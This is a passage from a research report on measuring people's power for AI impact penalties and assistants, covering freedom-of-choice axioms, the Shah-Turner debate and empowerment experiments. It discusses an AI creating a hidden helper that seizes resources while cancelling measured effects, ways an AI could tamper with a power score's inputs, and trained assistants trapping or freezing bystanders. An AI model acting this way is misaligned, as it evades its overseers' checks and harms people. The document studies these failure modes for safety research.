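One worked example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, so it must determine Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, where heads and tails have nearly equal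 chances of coming up more often.

The two light meters do much worse. A single reading leaves 0.469 bits of the lamp setting's 1 bit of uncertainty. Grouping observations can help. If each half of the room had 100 such independent meters, the setting could be inferred almost perfectly from either half. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Treating each roll as a separate observation gives a poor bound, while comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 should give a much better one. A modeller has a good technical reason to group observations, but different groupings can produce different latents.

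A weaker form of redundancy applies more widely. Suppose cold weather fogs a mirror and gives someone goose pimples. We cannot infer the exact temperature from either sign, but once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples. Researchers call the temperature a stochastic natural latent in such cases. They conjectured that whenever one exists, a deterministic natural latent also exists with comparable error. Each observation alone nearly determines a deterministic latent. In this example, it would be roughly whether the weather is cold enough to fog the mirror, provided that goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

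In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of this conjecture, but one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from January 2026, reported counterexamples to a step in the attempted proofs and numerical evidence for the conjecture itself. A new proof followed in August 2026. These are forum posts, and since the first proof failed, it makes sense to wait for independent checks of the new one. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on the conjecture.

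### States built from predictions

Another way to derive states from data is to group together histories of actions and observations that give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does next. Physicists call these groups causal states. Machine learning researchers use a related idea, predictive state representations, which describe a state by the probabilities of future observations.

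These states can include conditions that nobody observes directly. Suppose the principal can see only whether a lamp is lit, and its battery lasts ten hours. The lamp looks the same after one hour of use as after nine, but it has nine hours left in the first case and one in the second, so the two histories belong to different states. A model with only the states "lit" and "unlit" would omit the battery's remaining charge.

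Dust that never affects what the principal observes is left out of the state description, because it makes no difference to any prediction. POWER with a separate reward for each state therefore ranks room B above room A if she can see only the lamp, but A above B if she has a dust detector. The modeller no longer writes the list of states, but the list depends on what the principal can observe.

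## The argument that every measure must say which differences count

Every proposal so far needs some input that determines whether the dust counts, and a sceptic may suspect that any proposal would. In its strongest form, this view holds only that nobody can score every situation by the power it offers without first deciding which differences between outcomes count. That decision could be based on ethics, physics or the limits of eyesight.

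### Three demands that conflict

Suppose a score assigns a number to every finite set of options, whatever list of options the modeller uses. We might ask three things of it:

- Renaming: if giving the options in one set new names, one for one, produces another set, the two sets have the same score.
- Growth: adding an option to a set always raises its score.
- Splitting: replacing an option with variants that nobody has reason to tell apart leaves the score unchanged.

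Renaming keeps the modeller's own tastes out of the score, growth makes more choice count as more power, and splitting protects the score from irrelevant detail. No score can satisfy all three. The proof is new to this report. It uses a lamp that is off or bright, and dust that lies on the left or the right when the lamp is bright. Nobody cares which. Writing v for the score, we get

v{off, bright} = v{off, bright with dust left, bright with dust right}, by splitting

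v{off, bright with dust left, bright with dust right} > v{off, bright with dust left}, by growth

v{off, bright with dust left} = v{off, bright}, by renaming

So {off, bright} would have to score higher than itself.

Empowerment without noise and POWER with an independent reward for each state avoid the contradiction because they don't satisfy the splitting condition. Dividing "bright" in two raises both scores.

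If we give up the renaming demand, we can keep the other two. Suppose "off" and "bright" each have a weight of 1, and each of the two variants of "bright" has a weight of 0.5. Splitting "bright" then leaves the total at 2, and adding any option still raises the total. But {off, bright with dust left} totals 1.5. A room whose dust always lies on the left therefore scores 2 if the modeller ignores the dust and 1.5 if she records it, even though nobody cares where the dust lies.

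Giving up growth does not solve the problem, though it may seem the more natural choice because a second way of getting the same light is no use to anyone. Renaming and splitting by themselves already make the score worthless. Renaming implies that only the number of options matters. Splitting then implies that one option scores the same as two, two the same as three, and so on, so every set gets the same score. A useful score that respects splitting must therefore restrict renaming as well, for example by allowing only new names that keep equivalent options equivalent and different options different. We can then count groups of equivalent options, which gives two for {off, bright} and two for the longer set with both positions of the dust. This works only after somebody has said which options are equivalent.

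A defender of neutral measures could reject splitting altogether, because the phrase "nobody has reason to tell apart" already refers to people's values. This position is consistent, but it means counting every difference on the list, so whoever writes the list decides which differences count.

### Counting options in the theory of freedom

Economists met this problem when they tried to rank opportunity sets, which are sets of options from which a person may choose one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing the freedom of choice that such sets offer:

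- No choice: any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Expansion: a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms imply that it must rank sets by their number of options. {off} ties with {dim}, so adding "bright" to both makes {off, bright} tie with {dim, bright}. Likewise, {bright} ties with {amber}, so {dim, bright} ties with {dim, amber}. All pairs therefore tie, and the same steps extend this to larger sets of equal size. Since {off, bright} ranks above {off}, adding "amber" to both puts a set of three above a set of two. The axioms thus imply renaming and growth, so the ranking must violate splitting.

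Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result and suggested dropping independence. In their example, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a blue car. If we add a red car to both, independence implies that a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car, even though the two cars differ only in color.

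Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom instead. It implies that a person who can only walk home is as free as one who can only hop home on one leg, which he thought absurd given what people prefer. The philosopher Ian Carter's distinction between freedom and freedom of choice may help here. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (2004), he argues that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain one without gaining the other. The walker and the hopper both lack a choice, but that does not by itself make them equally free.

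Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had found a related conflict in 1982, caused by an inferior option instead of a duplicate. They kept the no-choice axiom and also required that adding an option increase freedom if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else in the set, and leave freedom unchanged otherwise. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} then increases freedom, while adding hopping to {walk} leaves it unchanged. So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} and exactly as much as {walk}, although {walk} and {hop} should tie under the no-choice axiom. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, derived a paradox from five conditions that he argues should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake.

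Cars differ from trains more than they differ from each other, so van Hees tested whether measuring how similar options are could repair independence. In his revised axiom, when the same new option is added to two sets that offer equal freedom, the set further from that option gains more freedom. If one set already offers more freedom than the other, it still does after the addition, provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

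Suppose a lamp has four equally spaced levels of brightness, and an option's distance from a set is its distance from the nearest member. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ties with {4}. Level 3 is further from 1 than from 4, so adding it puts {1, 3} above {3, 4}. Level 2 is one step from the nearest member of each set, so adding it leaves {1, 2, 3} above {2, 3, 4}. By the same reasoning, adding level 2 first puts {2, 4} above {1, 2}, and then adding level 3 leaves {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction when he uses the furthest member instead of the nearest.

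Other repairs give consistent but odd answers. If only the distance between the two most different options matters, people who may express only far-left and far-right opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Van Hees mentions that Nehring and Puppe's theory of diversity avoids such impossibility results, but it requires somebody to assign weights to attributes. A rule based on distances would likewise require somebody to say how far apart a train and a car are.

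### Traffic lights, worship and the physical size of actions

The philosopher Charles Taylor used the problem of counting to argue against the view that freedom is only the absence of interference by others. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), he compared Albania, where the communist government had banned religion, with Britain, where people could worship but met many more traffic lights. Many drivers stop at several red lights a day, while many believers worship publicly only once a week. If we count restricted acts, Albania could be the freer country. Taylor concluded that judgements about freedom depend on how important the restricted activities are.

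Carter nevertheless defended measuring overall freedom without ranking the worth of what people are free to do, most fully in his book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He explained in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), that he thinks freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that its value comes partly from freedom itself, apart from the value of being free to do any particular thing. If so, we want to know how much freedom a person has. Weighting her options by their worth measures how good they are, which we could describe without mentioning freedom. The same is true of power, as the example of the lamp stuck on bright showed.

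To measure how much action is available to a person, Carter has to say what makes two actions different. He distinguishes them by where and when they occur, so describing a single movement as "moving a finger", "pressing a switch" and "welcoming a guest" does not turn it into three actions. He also considers which actions are compossible, meaning that a person could perform them together. For example, she can't both cross a junction and wait at it during the same minute. Her freedom is roughly the proportion of conceivable combinations of compossible actions that nobody prevents her from performing.

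Counting combinations of actions can reverse Taylor's result. Suppose a driver's week has 100 periods, with ten possible actions in each, including worshipping and crossing a junction. Red lights rule out crossing in 20 periods, which leaves about one in eight (0.9²⁰) of the possible weeks. A ban on worship applies in all 100 periods, including those in which she would never have worshipped, and leaves about one in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). By this measure, she loses much more freedom to the ban than to the lights.

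The result changes again if we split an action. Suppose the driver can cross the junction along any of ten strips of road, and we list these as separate actions. Each period then has 19 actions. The red lights leave (9/19)²⁰ of the possible weeks, or about one in three million, while the ban leaves (18/19)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 220. The lights now take away more freedom than the ban, although neither the roads nor the laws have changed.

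Measuring the physical extent of the actions instead of counting them would solve this problem, because the ten strips together cover no more road than before. Such a measure doesn't change when an action is split, but it can change when actions are renamed, since larger actions now count for more. However, it would rate pushing a wardrobe across a bedroom as a greater freedom than marking a ballot paper, because it involves much more matter and space, and few people would agree. The philosopher Matthew Kramer therefore multiplies physical extent by a factor that reflects value. Carter objects that this mixes up how much freedom somebody has with how much its particular uses are worth.

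In a 2003 article, Sugden agreed that opportunity is valuable as such, but denied that there is any value-neutral way to measure action, and so concluded that nobody can measure opportunity. Carter replies by distinguishing three properties of a concept:

- It is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms.
- It is value-neutral to the extent that it doesn't favour one ethical position over others.
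- It is value-independent if one can justify its definition without appealing to ethics at all.

Carter thinks Sugden's argument rules out, at most, a value-independent measure. His own measure must be value-free, but he allows that there can be ethical reasons for focusing on the physical side of action. In his interview with Costella, Carter also acknowledges that his particular metric may need revision if it departs too far from common-sense comparisons.

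This is a good answer to Sugden, and it shows that a formula can measure freedom without mentioning anyone's values. It doesn't refute the sceptic, who claims only that somebody must choose which differences count. Carter chooses physical differences and gives reasons for his choice. In room A, his approach would count moving the dust, because that makes a physical difference, even if the principal only wants to read.

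### Shah's doubt and Turner's replies

In 2018, Rohin Shah doubted that an impact measure could be both useful and as neutral as Turner's list of requirements demanded. His modest standard for usefulness was that the measure should by itself rule out every scenario in which humanity dies out, while still letting AI systems do most of what people already used them for.

Shah's example was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values cannot allow AlphaGo in our world while forbidding it in that one. Shah concluded that a measure of impact either depends on values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or prevents the AI from doing anything useful.

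Shah also showed that neutrality is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. Suppose an AI can get a reward of at most 1, gets 0 for doing nothing, and receives a penalty of 2 for doing anything else. It will always do nothing. Shah argued that this penalty meets every item on Turner's list except the requirement that impact be a natural concept, though he granted that two other items were debatable.

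Turner replied that AlphaGo has little "objective" impact and asked for an example of a terrible outcome that also has little objective impact, which he had not yet seen. Shah suspected that if people had cared about Go, they would have found arguments that AlphaGo obviously had a high impact. Turner complained that this criticism did not seem falsifiable.

Turner's later, better answer was that an AI could win at Go while leaving people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. Only someone whose goal was never to lose would suffer a permanent loss, and he thought human goals were not like that. Shah accepted that his example was extreme, but asked whether the same reasoning would excuse breaking a vase, since people can buy another.

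Turner answered that it would if breaking vases were the AI's task. Breaking a vase has a large impact in a small grid world with no replacements, but a small impact in a world with shops. The penalty for winning at Go likewise depends on whether the AI models itself as a machine playing a game in a wider world or treats the board as the whole world. This reply supports the sceptic, because the same moves on the same board can have a large or small impact depending on what the model includes.

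Another participant imagined an AI that creates a hidden helper, which takes over resources everywhere but cancels every effect the impact measure would register. Turner thought the helper would inevitably change what other agents could achieve, so his measure would penalise it. The participant replied that the helper could also return what it took and compensate anyone it hindered. It is unclear whether such a helper is possible, but an AI under pressure to keep its score low has an incentive to look for differences the measure leaves out.

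### Impacts that matter whatever one's goals

In a later series of posts, Turner made a positive case for objective impact. He imagined robots on a distant planet who value only their pebble collections. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, it would be a disaster for the robots, but people on Earth would have no reason of their own to mind. If somebody began torturing humans on another planet, people would care but the robots wouldn't. An asteroid striking Earth, however, would matter both to humans and to any pebble collectors living there, because pebble collectors also need to stay alive to pursue their goal.

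Turner divides impact into value impact, which matters to agents with particular goals, and objective impact, which matters to agents in general. A promotion can have both, since a person may care about the new position itself, and the extra money is useful for many purposes. Objective impact still depends on where an agent is. For example, the asteroid makes no difference to robots that stayed on their own planet.

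Some agents, such as one that considers all outcomes equally good, don't fit this account. Turner answers that these agents are contrived and make up a small share of any reasonable distribution of goals. Deciding which distributions are reasonable also requires judgement, but people can disagree a lot about that and still reach the same verdict about the asteroid.

One reason is that a complete loss of influence looks the same under any description. If nothing a person does affects the outcomes on a detailed list, nothing she does affects those on a shorter version of the list either. Her empowerment is 0 bits in both cases, the lowest possible value. So we can say that death or total paralysis takes away a person's power without first settling whether the dust counts. We might use an impact measure to forbid an AI from causing such losses even if the measure can't rank rooms A and B.

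Some comparisons between people who both have influence also hold however we group the outcomes. If one person can bring about everything that another can, she still can after we merge any of the outcomes, as we saw with the dominance order. She can therefore bring about outcomes in at least as many groups as the other person can.

The conflict between the three demands arises for any transitive ranking that has the same ties, even one that doesn't use numbers. The dominance order avoids the conflict by leaving {off, bright} and {off, dim} unranked, although the renaming demand requires them to tie. It satisfies only a weaker version of that demand, in which renaming the options in every set at once leaves its rankings unchanged.

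We can rank more pairs if we know roughly what people care about. The economist James Foster studied a rule under which one set offers at least as much freedom as another if everyone in a reference group likes their favorite option in the first set at least as much as their favorite in the second. Similarly, we can settle a comparison based on weights if every weight within a range gives the same ranking. For example, under the earlier formula, everyone who values a dust position at anywhere between zero and a quarter of a lamp setting chooses room B.

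Foster also extended his rule to a complete ranking. For each set, he counts the options that everybody in the group finds no better than the set's best option. Suppose each lamp setting is somebody's favourite and nobody cares about the dust. If we list only the lamp settings, the count is 2 for room A and 3 for room B. If we list four places for the dust under every lamp setting, the counts become 8 and 12. Room B's count includes dim light with the dust in places where it never lies in room B, because nobody finds that better than the dim light room B offers. Room B therefore stays ahead, which improves on counting available options. But if a modeller lists the four places only under a bright lamp, perhaps because the dust is hard to see in weaker light, the count is 5 for room A and still 3 for room B.

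The sceptic's argument is strongest when a change removes some abilities and adds others. One participant in the 2018 discussion expected most of the danger from AI to take this form. People would rely on AI systems to cope with a world that was changing ever faster, and would gradually lose the ability to choose where they were going. He asked what "low impact" could mean for an AI meant to help in such a world, where the intended changes might be as large as the harmful ones. Turner answered that limiting each system's impact would at least slow the process, provided that the combined effect of many systems stayed within the sum of their limits. Such limits might slow the process, but deciding whether a particular exchange leaves people with more or less power still requires weighing what they lose against what they gain.

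## What the disagreement turns on and what experiments show

Researchers disagree about how far a measure of power should go in weighing what people lose to AI systems against what they gain. They also disagree about whether it helps to replace the list of states with another input. Both disagreements would matter less if machines behaved much the same whichever description they used, and experiments can test that.

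### Uses that need a complete ranking

Heitzig and Potham give every situation a number, while Oberman starts from an order that leaves many pairs unranked. Much of this disagreement comes from what they want a measure for. Heitzig and Potham want an objective that an AI can pursue. Their robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(average of 2^(−L))^(−β)

where L is the long-term power of all the people affected, in the state that follows the action, and β sets how strongly the robot favours better actions. Suppose one action leads to L = 1 for certain, and another leads to L = 0 or L = 3 with equal chance. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5625. With β = 5, the robot picks the certain result about 1.8 times as often, even though the gamble has the higher average L. This calculation depends on how far apart the situations are, so even a complete ranking without numbers would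 not be enough.

An AI can use a dominance order to rule out any action that leaves people with less power than some other available action would. If several actions remain, the AI needs another rule to choose between them, and whoever writes that rule decides the comparisons that the order leaves open. Impact penalties such as relative reachability must be numbers, because designers subtract them from a reward.

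A veto requires less. Suppose an assistant has its own job, such as cleaning, and may do it in any way that does not reduce the principal's power. A permissive veto forbids an action only if her new situation would rank below her present one. A strict veto allows an action only if her new situation would rank at least as high as her present one.

The permissive veto can let through a clear loss in stages. Suppose the principal can set her lamp to off or bright, and only the lamp counts. The assistant moves her to a room where the lamp is always dim. The veto allows the move because the order doesn't rank the two rooms, since only the new one offers dim light. The assistant then moves her to a room where the lamp is always off. The order doesn't rank this pair either, so the veto allows the second move too. She has now lost the bright setting and gained nothing.

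Comparing each new room with her starting room would block the second move but still allow the first, which leaves her no choice of lighting. A further rule against leaving her without any influence would block the first move too, unless the list includes dust she can steer in the new room. The strict veto avoids these problems but forbids every trade of one ability for another, even ones she would welcome.

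Both kinds of veto depend on the description, even though refining it can never reverse the order. If only the lamp counts, room D, with all four lamp settings, ranks above room A. The permissive veto then forbids moving her from D to A, and the strict veto allows moving her from A to D. If the dust counts too, the order no longer ranks the two rooms, so the permissive veto allows the move to A and the strict veto forbids the move to D. Refining the description can make a permissive veto weaker and a strict one stronger.

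A complete score can also give people something close to a veto. Heitzig and Potham require that some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who started with equal power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and ξ, the parameter for aversion to inequality, is 1. The sum in the formula for their combined power is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and a lower sum is better. If one person falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so the sum rises however much the other gains. If the person falls only to 0.5 bits, raising the other to about 1.77 bits offsets the loss. These limits shift if somebody divides a goal.

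Measuring how much power a person has lost also requires a numerical utility function, but only for that person. Oberman calculates the value of what she could have attained without the adviser and subtracts the value of how she now behaves with it, judging both by the utility function she had at the start. His theorem that an adviser's influence never increases what she can guarantee requires only her preference order.

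The choice between an order and a score therefore depends mainly on the intended use. To be good enough for a veto, an order must also rank enough actions. If it ranks as few options as Tarsney expects, a permissive veto would almost never intervene, and a strict one would block nearly everything. Researchers could check this in a simulated household by counting how many of an assistant's possible actions the order ranks against doing nothing.

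### Who supplies the input and who can change it

A sceptic can argue that each alternative to a list of states only moves the modeller's choice elsewhere, and defenders can reply that some choices are easier to justify than others. The proposals differ in who supplies the input, whether evidence can correct it, and how an AI could tamper with it.

| Basis of the measure | Input it needs | Who sets the input | What evidence can check | How an AI could alter it |
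|---|---|---|---|---|
| States (empowerment, POWER, reachability) | A list of states | The modeller | The model's predictions, but not the right level of detail | By editing or relearning the model |
| Achievable futures (dominance order) | A list of outcomes that count | The modeller | The model's predictions, but not which outcomes should count | By editing or relearning the model |
| Goals | A list of goals and a model of how people pursue them | The modeller or a language model | How people behave, but not how to divide their goals | By adding or splitting goals |
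| Policies | Which policies a person can install, and which count as different | The modeller | Whether she can install them | By offering settings that never matter |
| Actions and observations | An interface and a time window | The modeller, within the limits of the person's body | What she can do and perceive | By changing her sensors or what they show |
| Features | A list of features and their weights | The overseers | What they say they care about, but not what they have overlooked | By influencing their answers |
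| Choices between menus | A ranking of menus | The principal, using menus that a modeller describes | Whether her later choices fit the ranking | By shaping her tastes |
| Shared variables in data | Observations and a way to divide them | The modeller | Whether a shared variable exists, but not the right division | By changing what the cameras record |

Some of these changes help somebody who only wants to measure power. A modeller can use an eye test to correct a list of observations, but has no test that could show that dust has exactly four places to settle. Overseers' answers about features may be no more accurate than a modeller's guess, but asking for them gives a say to people who have to live with the result.

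The sceptic is right that the modeller still makes part of the choice, but a measure is better when people can correct half of its input than when they can correct none of it.

The ability to check an input offers less protection if an AI is trying to raise the score. For example, the principal would pass an eye test in front of a screen that shows whatever she selects. One remedy is to fix the input before the AI starts work, as Oberman does with the principal's utility function, but this ignores her later changes of mind. Oberman also acknowledges that he keeps comparing her with her original unassisted self, even though skills can fade with disuse.

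Two tests would help settle whether a new input is an improvement. In the first, several modellers would independently describe the same rooms, some by listing states and others by listing goals. If the lists of goals led to the same ranking more often than the lists of states did, that would be evidence for using goals. In the second, an AI would try to raise each score without giving the person any ability she wanted, and researchers would record how much the score rose.

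### Two encodings in SafeLife

The examples with lamps and dust show that a description can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens when a machine learns from experience. Reversals might be rare, because learning systems compress what they observe and could discard irrelevant details. Even then, the ranking would depend on which details the system keeps, and these may be hard to inspect.

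An early experiment compared two such choices. It used SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) as a way to measure progress in avoiding side effects. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places. The reward doesn't penalize damage to the fragile green patterns, so such damage counts as a side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley thought penalties based on attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds.

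Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave the agent one auxiliary reward besides its task and penalised it by

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

Here Q is a learned estimate of how much auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after an action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In one version, a neural network learned from 100,000 frames of random play to compress each simplified picture of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. In the other, the reward was a randomly weighted sum of the parts of the simplified picture. Neither reward was designed around green cells. The researchers trained the agents on four sets of eight levels for each task, with up to five runs per set.

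Agents with the learned encoder did less damage than agents with random weights. On the easiest building task, agents with the encoder caused 27.8% of the damage that the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. Agents with random weights did about as much damage as an unpenalised agent that used another algorithm. On a task of removing red cells, the encoder reduced damage by a quarter, while random weights made no difference. The gap was smaller on a task where new cells appeared at random. Damage there fell to 39% with the encoder and 52% with random weights.

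Turner and colleagues also let the encoder use 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers and drew auxiliary rewards from them. In most settings, damage was greater when the encoder used more numbers. They suggest that the richer rewards were harder for the agents to learn, which would make the penalty less accurate. If so, a finer description can make behaviour worse even if it captures more of what matters.

This experiment varied the description, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from that because λ, which scales the penalty, also differed. It rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training with the encoder but stayed at 0.001 with random weights. The published results are also averages of reward and damage, so they don't show how often the two versions would choose different actions in the same position. And the penalty protected the agent's own ability to collect reward, which is only an indirect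 way of protecting a person's power.

### Representations learned for an assistant

More recent systems measure a person's influence directly. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's "effective empowerment", which is the influence she actually exerts on future states rather than the most she could exert.

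Their method avoids counting states. One neural network represents the present state together with the actions of the person and the robot, a second leaves out the person's action, and a third represents a future state. In training, the networks learn to pick out the future that really followed from a set of alternatives. The robot's reward is then

(φ(state, robot's action, person's action) − φ′(state, robot's action)) · ψ(future state)

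where φ, φ′ and ψ are the outputs of the three networks. The reward is high when knowing the person's action makes the actual future much easier to predict.

Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, with a program that imitated human play as its partner. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with their assistant, 69.3 with one that moved at random, and 5.1 with one that used an older method, which measured how widely the final states varied under random play. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the corresponding scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 5.7. These results show that an assistant can help without knowing the person's goal. They also show that the method of estimating empowerment can matter a great deal, though the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the state description.

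The description itself stayed fixed. The researchers varied how far ahead the assistant looked and whether the networks took the robot's action into account, but not which features of the kitchen belonged to the state. Nor does the training procedure remove irrelevant features that a person controls. With enough data and large enough networks, the difference between the two match scores approaches, up to a constant,

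log [P(future state | state, both actions) / P(future state | state, robot's action)]

The measure's average is the mutual information over whatever states the designers supplied, so a perfectly trained network will count dust if a person can steer it. A smaller network might ignore the dust, but it might also ignore something important.

The guarantee that links effective empowerment to the person's own rewards also depends on the list of states. Myers and colleagues assume that her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states. With only "off" and "bright" on the list, bright light receives half of the total on average. Splitting "bright" into four states, one for each position of the dust, raises its average share to four fifths.

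They also warn that maximising empowerment could conflict with what people want. A family with a child has fewer choices of where to travel, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children. Whether having a child reduces the parents' options again depends on what the model includes. They lose options if it includes only holiday destinations, but may gain some if it also includes what they can do with a child.

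### Random wording and varied error messages

A description is easy to vary in text because many sentences can describe the same state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) adapted the same kind of estimate to language models that act over several steps. An embedding model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The estimate measures the language model's influence, not that of a person it serves.

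In two small games, a grid with movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between rods), the researchers could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting transitions. They then had a small language model reword the observations in many ways and measured how much the results of counting and the embedding method differed from the direct calculation on the original states. In the grid, the typical error was 0.302 bits for counting and 0.048 bits for the embedding method. In the Tower of Hanoi, it was 0.438 bits for counting and 0.127 bits for the embedding method.

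This experiment is a fair test of refinements that add random detail. The wording carried no information about what the agent had done, so with unlimited data it would not have changed the result. Counting failed because each sentence occurred too rarely to give reliable frequencies, and the embeddings largely solved that problem. The experiment doesn't show what happens if the agent can control an irrelevant detail.

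Another experiment measured empowerment in three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on customer-service tasks that required software tools. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did performance. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models made many kinds of invalid request, and each kind produced a different error message. Because the messages depended on the requests, the method counted them as control.

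The error messages play the same role as the dust in room A. A description that put all failed requests in one category would remove this source of influence, but Song and colleagues did not try one. An embedding may place two wordings of the same message close together, but nothing causes it to merge messages that report different errors, even if they all leave the customer without help.

The measure was more useful for detecting large gains in access. In a version of an online shop where the agent had to find a password and log in, entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. True mutual information can't be negative, so the average error for invalid attempts was at least 0.094 bits. The difference between valid and invalid logins is still clear despite an error of that size, but close comparisons are unreliable. On tasks that used a copy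 of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 5%, yet GPT-4o-mini had the slightly higher estimate, 0.42 bits against 0.39. Repeated estimates for GPT-4o-mini varied by more than this gap. All these models are now well behind the frontier, but the problem with error messages comes from the method and could affect newer models.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Work on assistants also shows how much it matters whose power one measures. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

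They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

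Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, and others narrowed a passage or trapped the bystander in a corner. The largest difference appeared when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and stops them. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to interfere.

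These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The program that generated the layouts surrounded the user with boxes at the start, and another choice of baseline might give different rates. The experiment does show that the assistant's objective can matter greatly even when the layouts stay the same.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In a further test with 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106. Maximising the sum increased it in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Adding the two scores requires a complete ranking and a common scale, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure does not determine how much weight each person should get.

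The description stays fixed throughout. The formula refers to the state of the whole world, but the program varies the person's first action, lets everyone move at random, and records only which square she occupies after three steps. Recording only her square leaves out most irrelevant details, but it also leaves out any influence she has on things other than her own position.

A small change to such a description could remove the assistant's reason to help. Suppose a person can try to step in four directions, and we measure her empowerment over one step. In an open space, she can reach four squares, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes surround her, she can't move and it is 0 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment would move a box. Now suppose each attempted step also turns her to face that way, and the description records the direction. Her empowerment is then 2 bits even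 when she can't move, and freeing her no longer raises it.

### One task under several descriptions

Heitzig and Potham have promised a companion paper that tests their approach in practice. Such a test would have to change only the description to find out how much descriptions matter. None of the four experiments above shows how often a new description changes both the ranking of situations and a trained agent's actions.

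Researchers could start with a grid like the one Yang and colleagues used, which is small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. One description could record only the person's square. Others could add the direction she faces, the positions of the boxes, or a mark on the floor that she can change. Another should add a mark that changes at random, since the measures respond differently to random details. Researchers could train an assistant on each description, with the same layouts and amount of training. Where the score serves as a penalty, they would also have to adjust its weight, because a longer description can change the size of the score as well as the ranking.

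The researchers would first report the share of pairs of situations whose ranking reverses, counting new ties separately. They would then report the share of situations in which the trained assistants choose different actions. Two assistants trained on the same description may also differ by chance, so the researchers would need several training runs on each description for comparison. They should also record how often the person reaches her goals, as a check that doesn't depend on any of the scores.

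Suppose assistants trained on the same description disagree in 3% of situations, and assistants trained on different descriptions disagree in 4%. The choice of description would make little difference to what the assistant does in that grid. If assistants trained on different descriptions disagreed in 30% of situations instead, a designer would have good reason to decide which details count before training an assistant to protect anyone's power.
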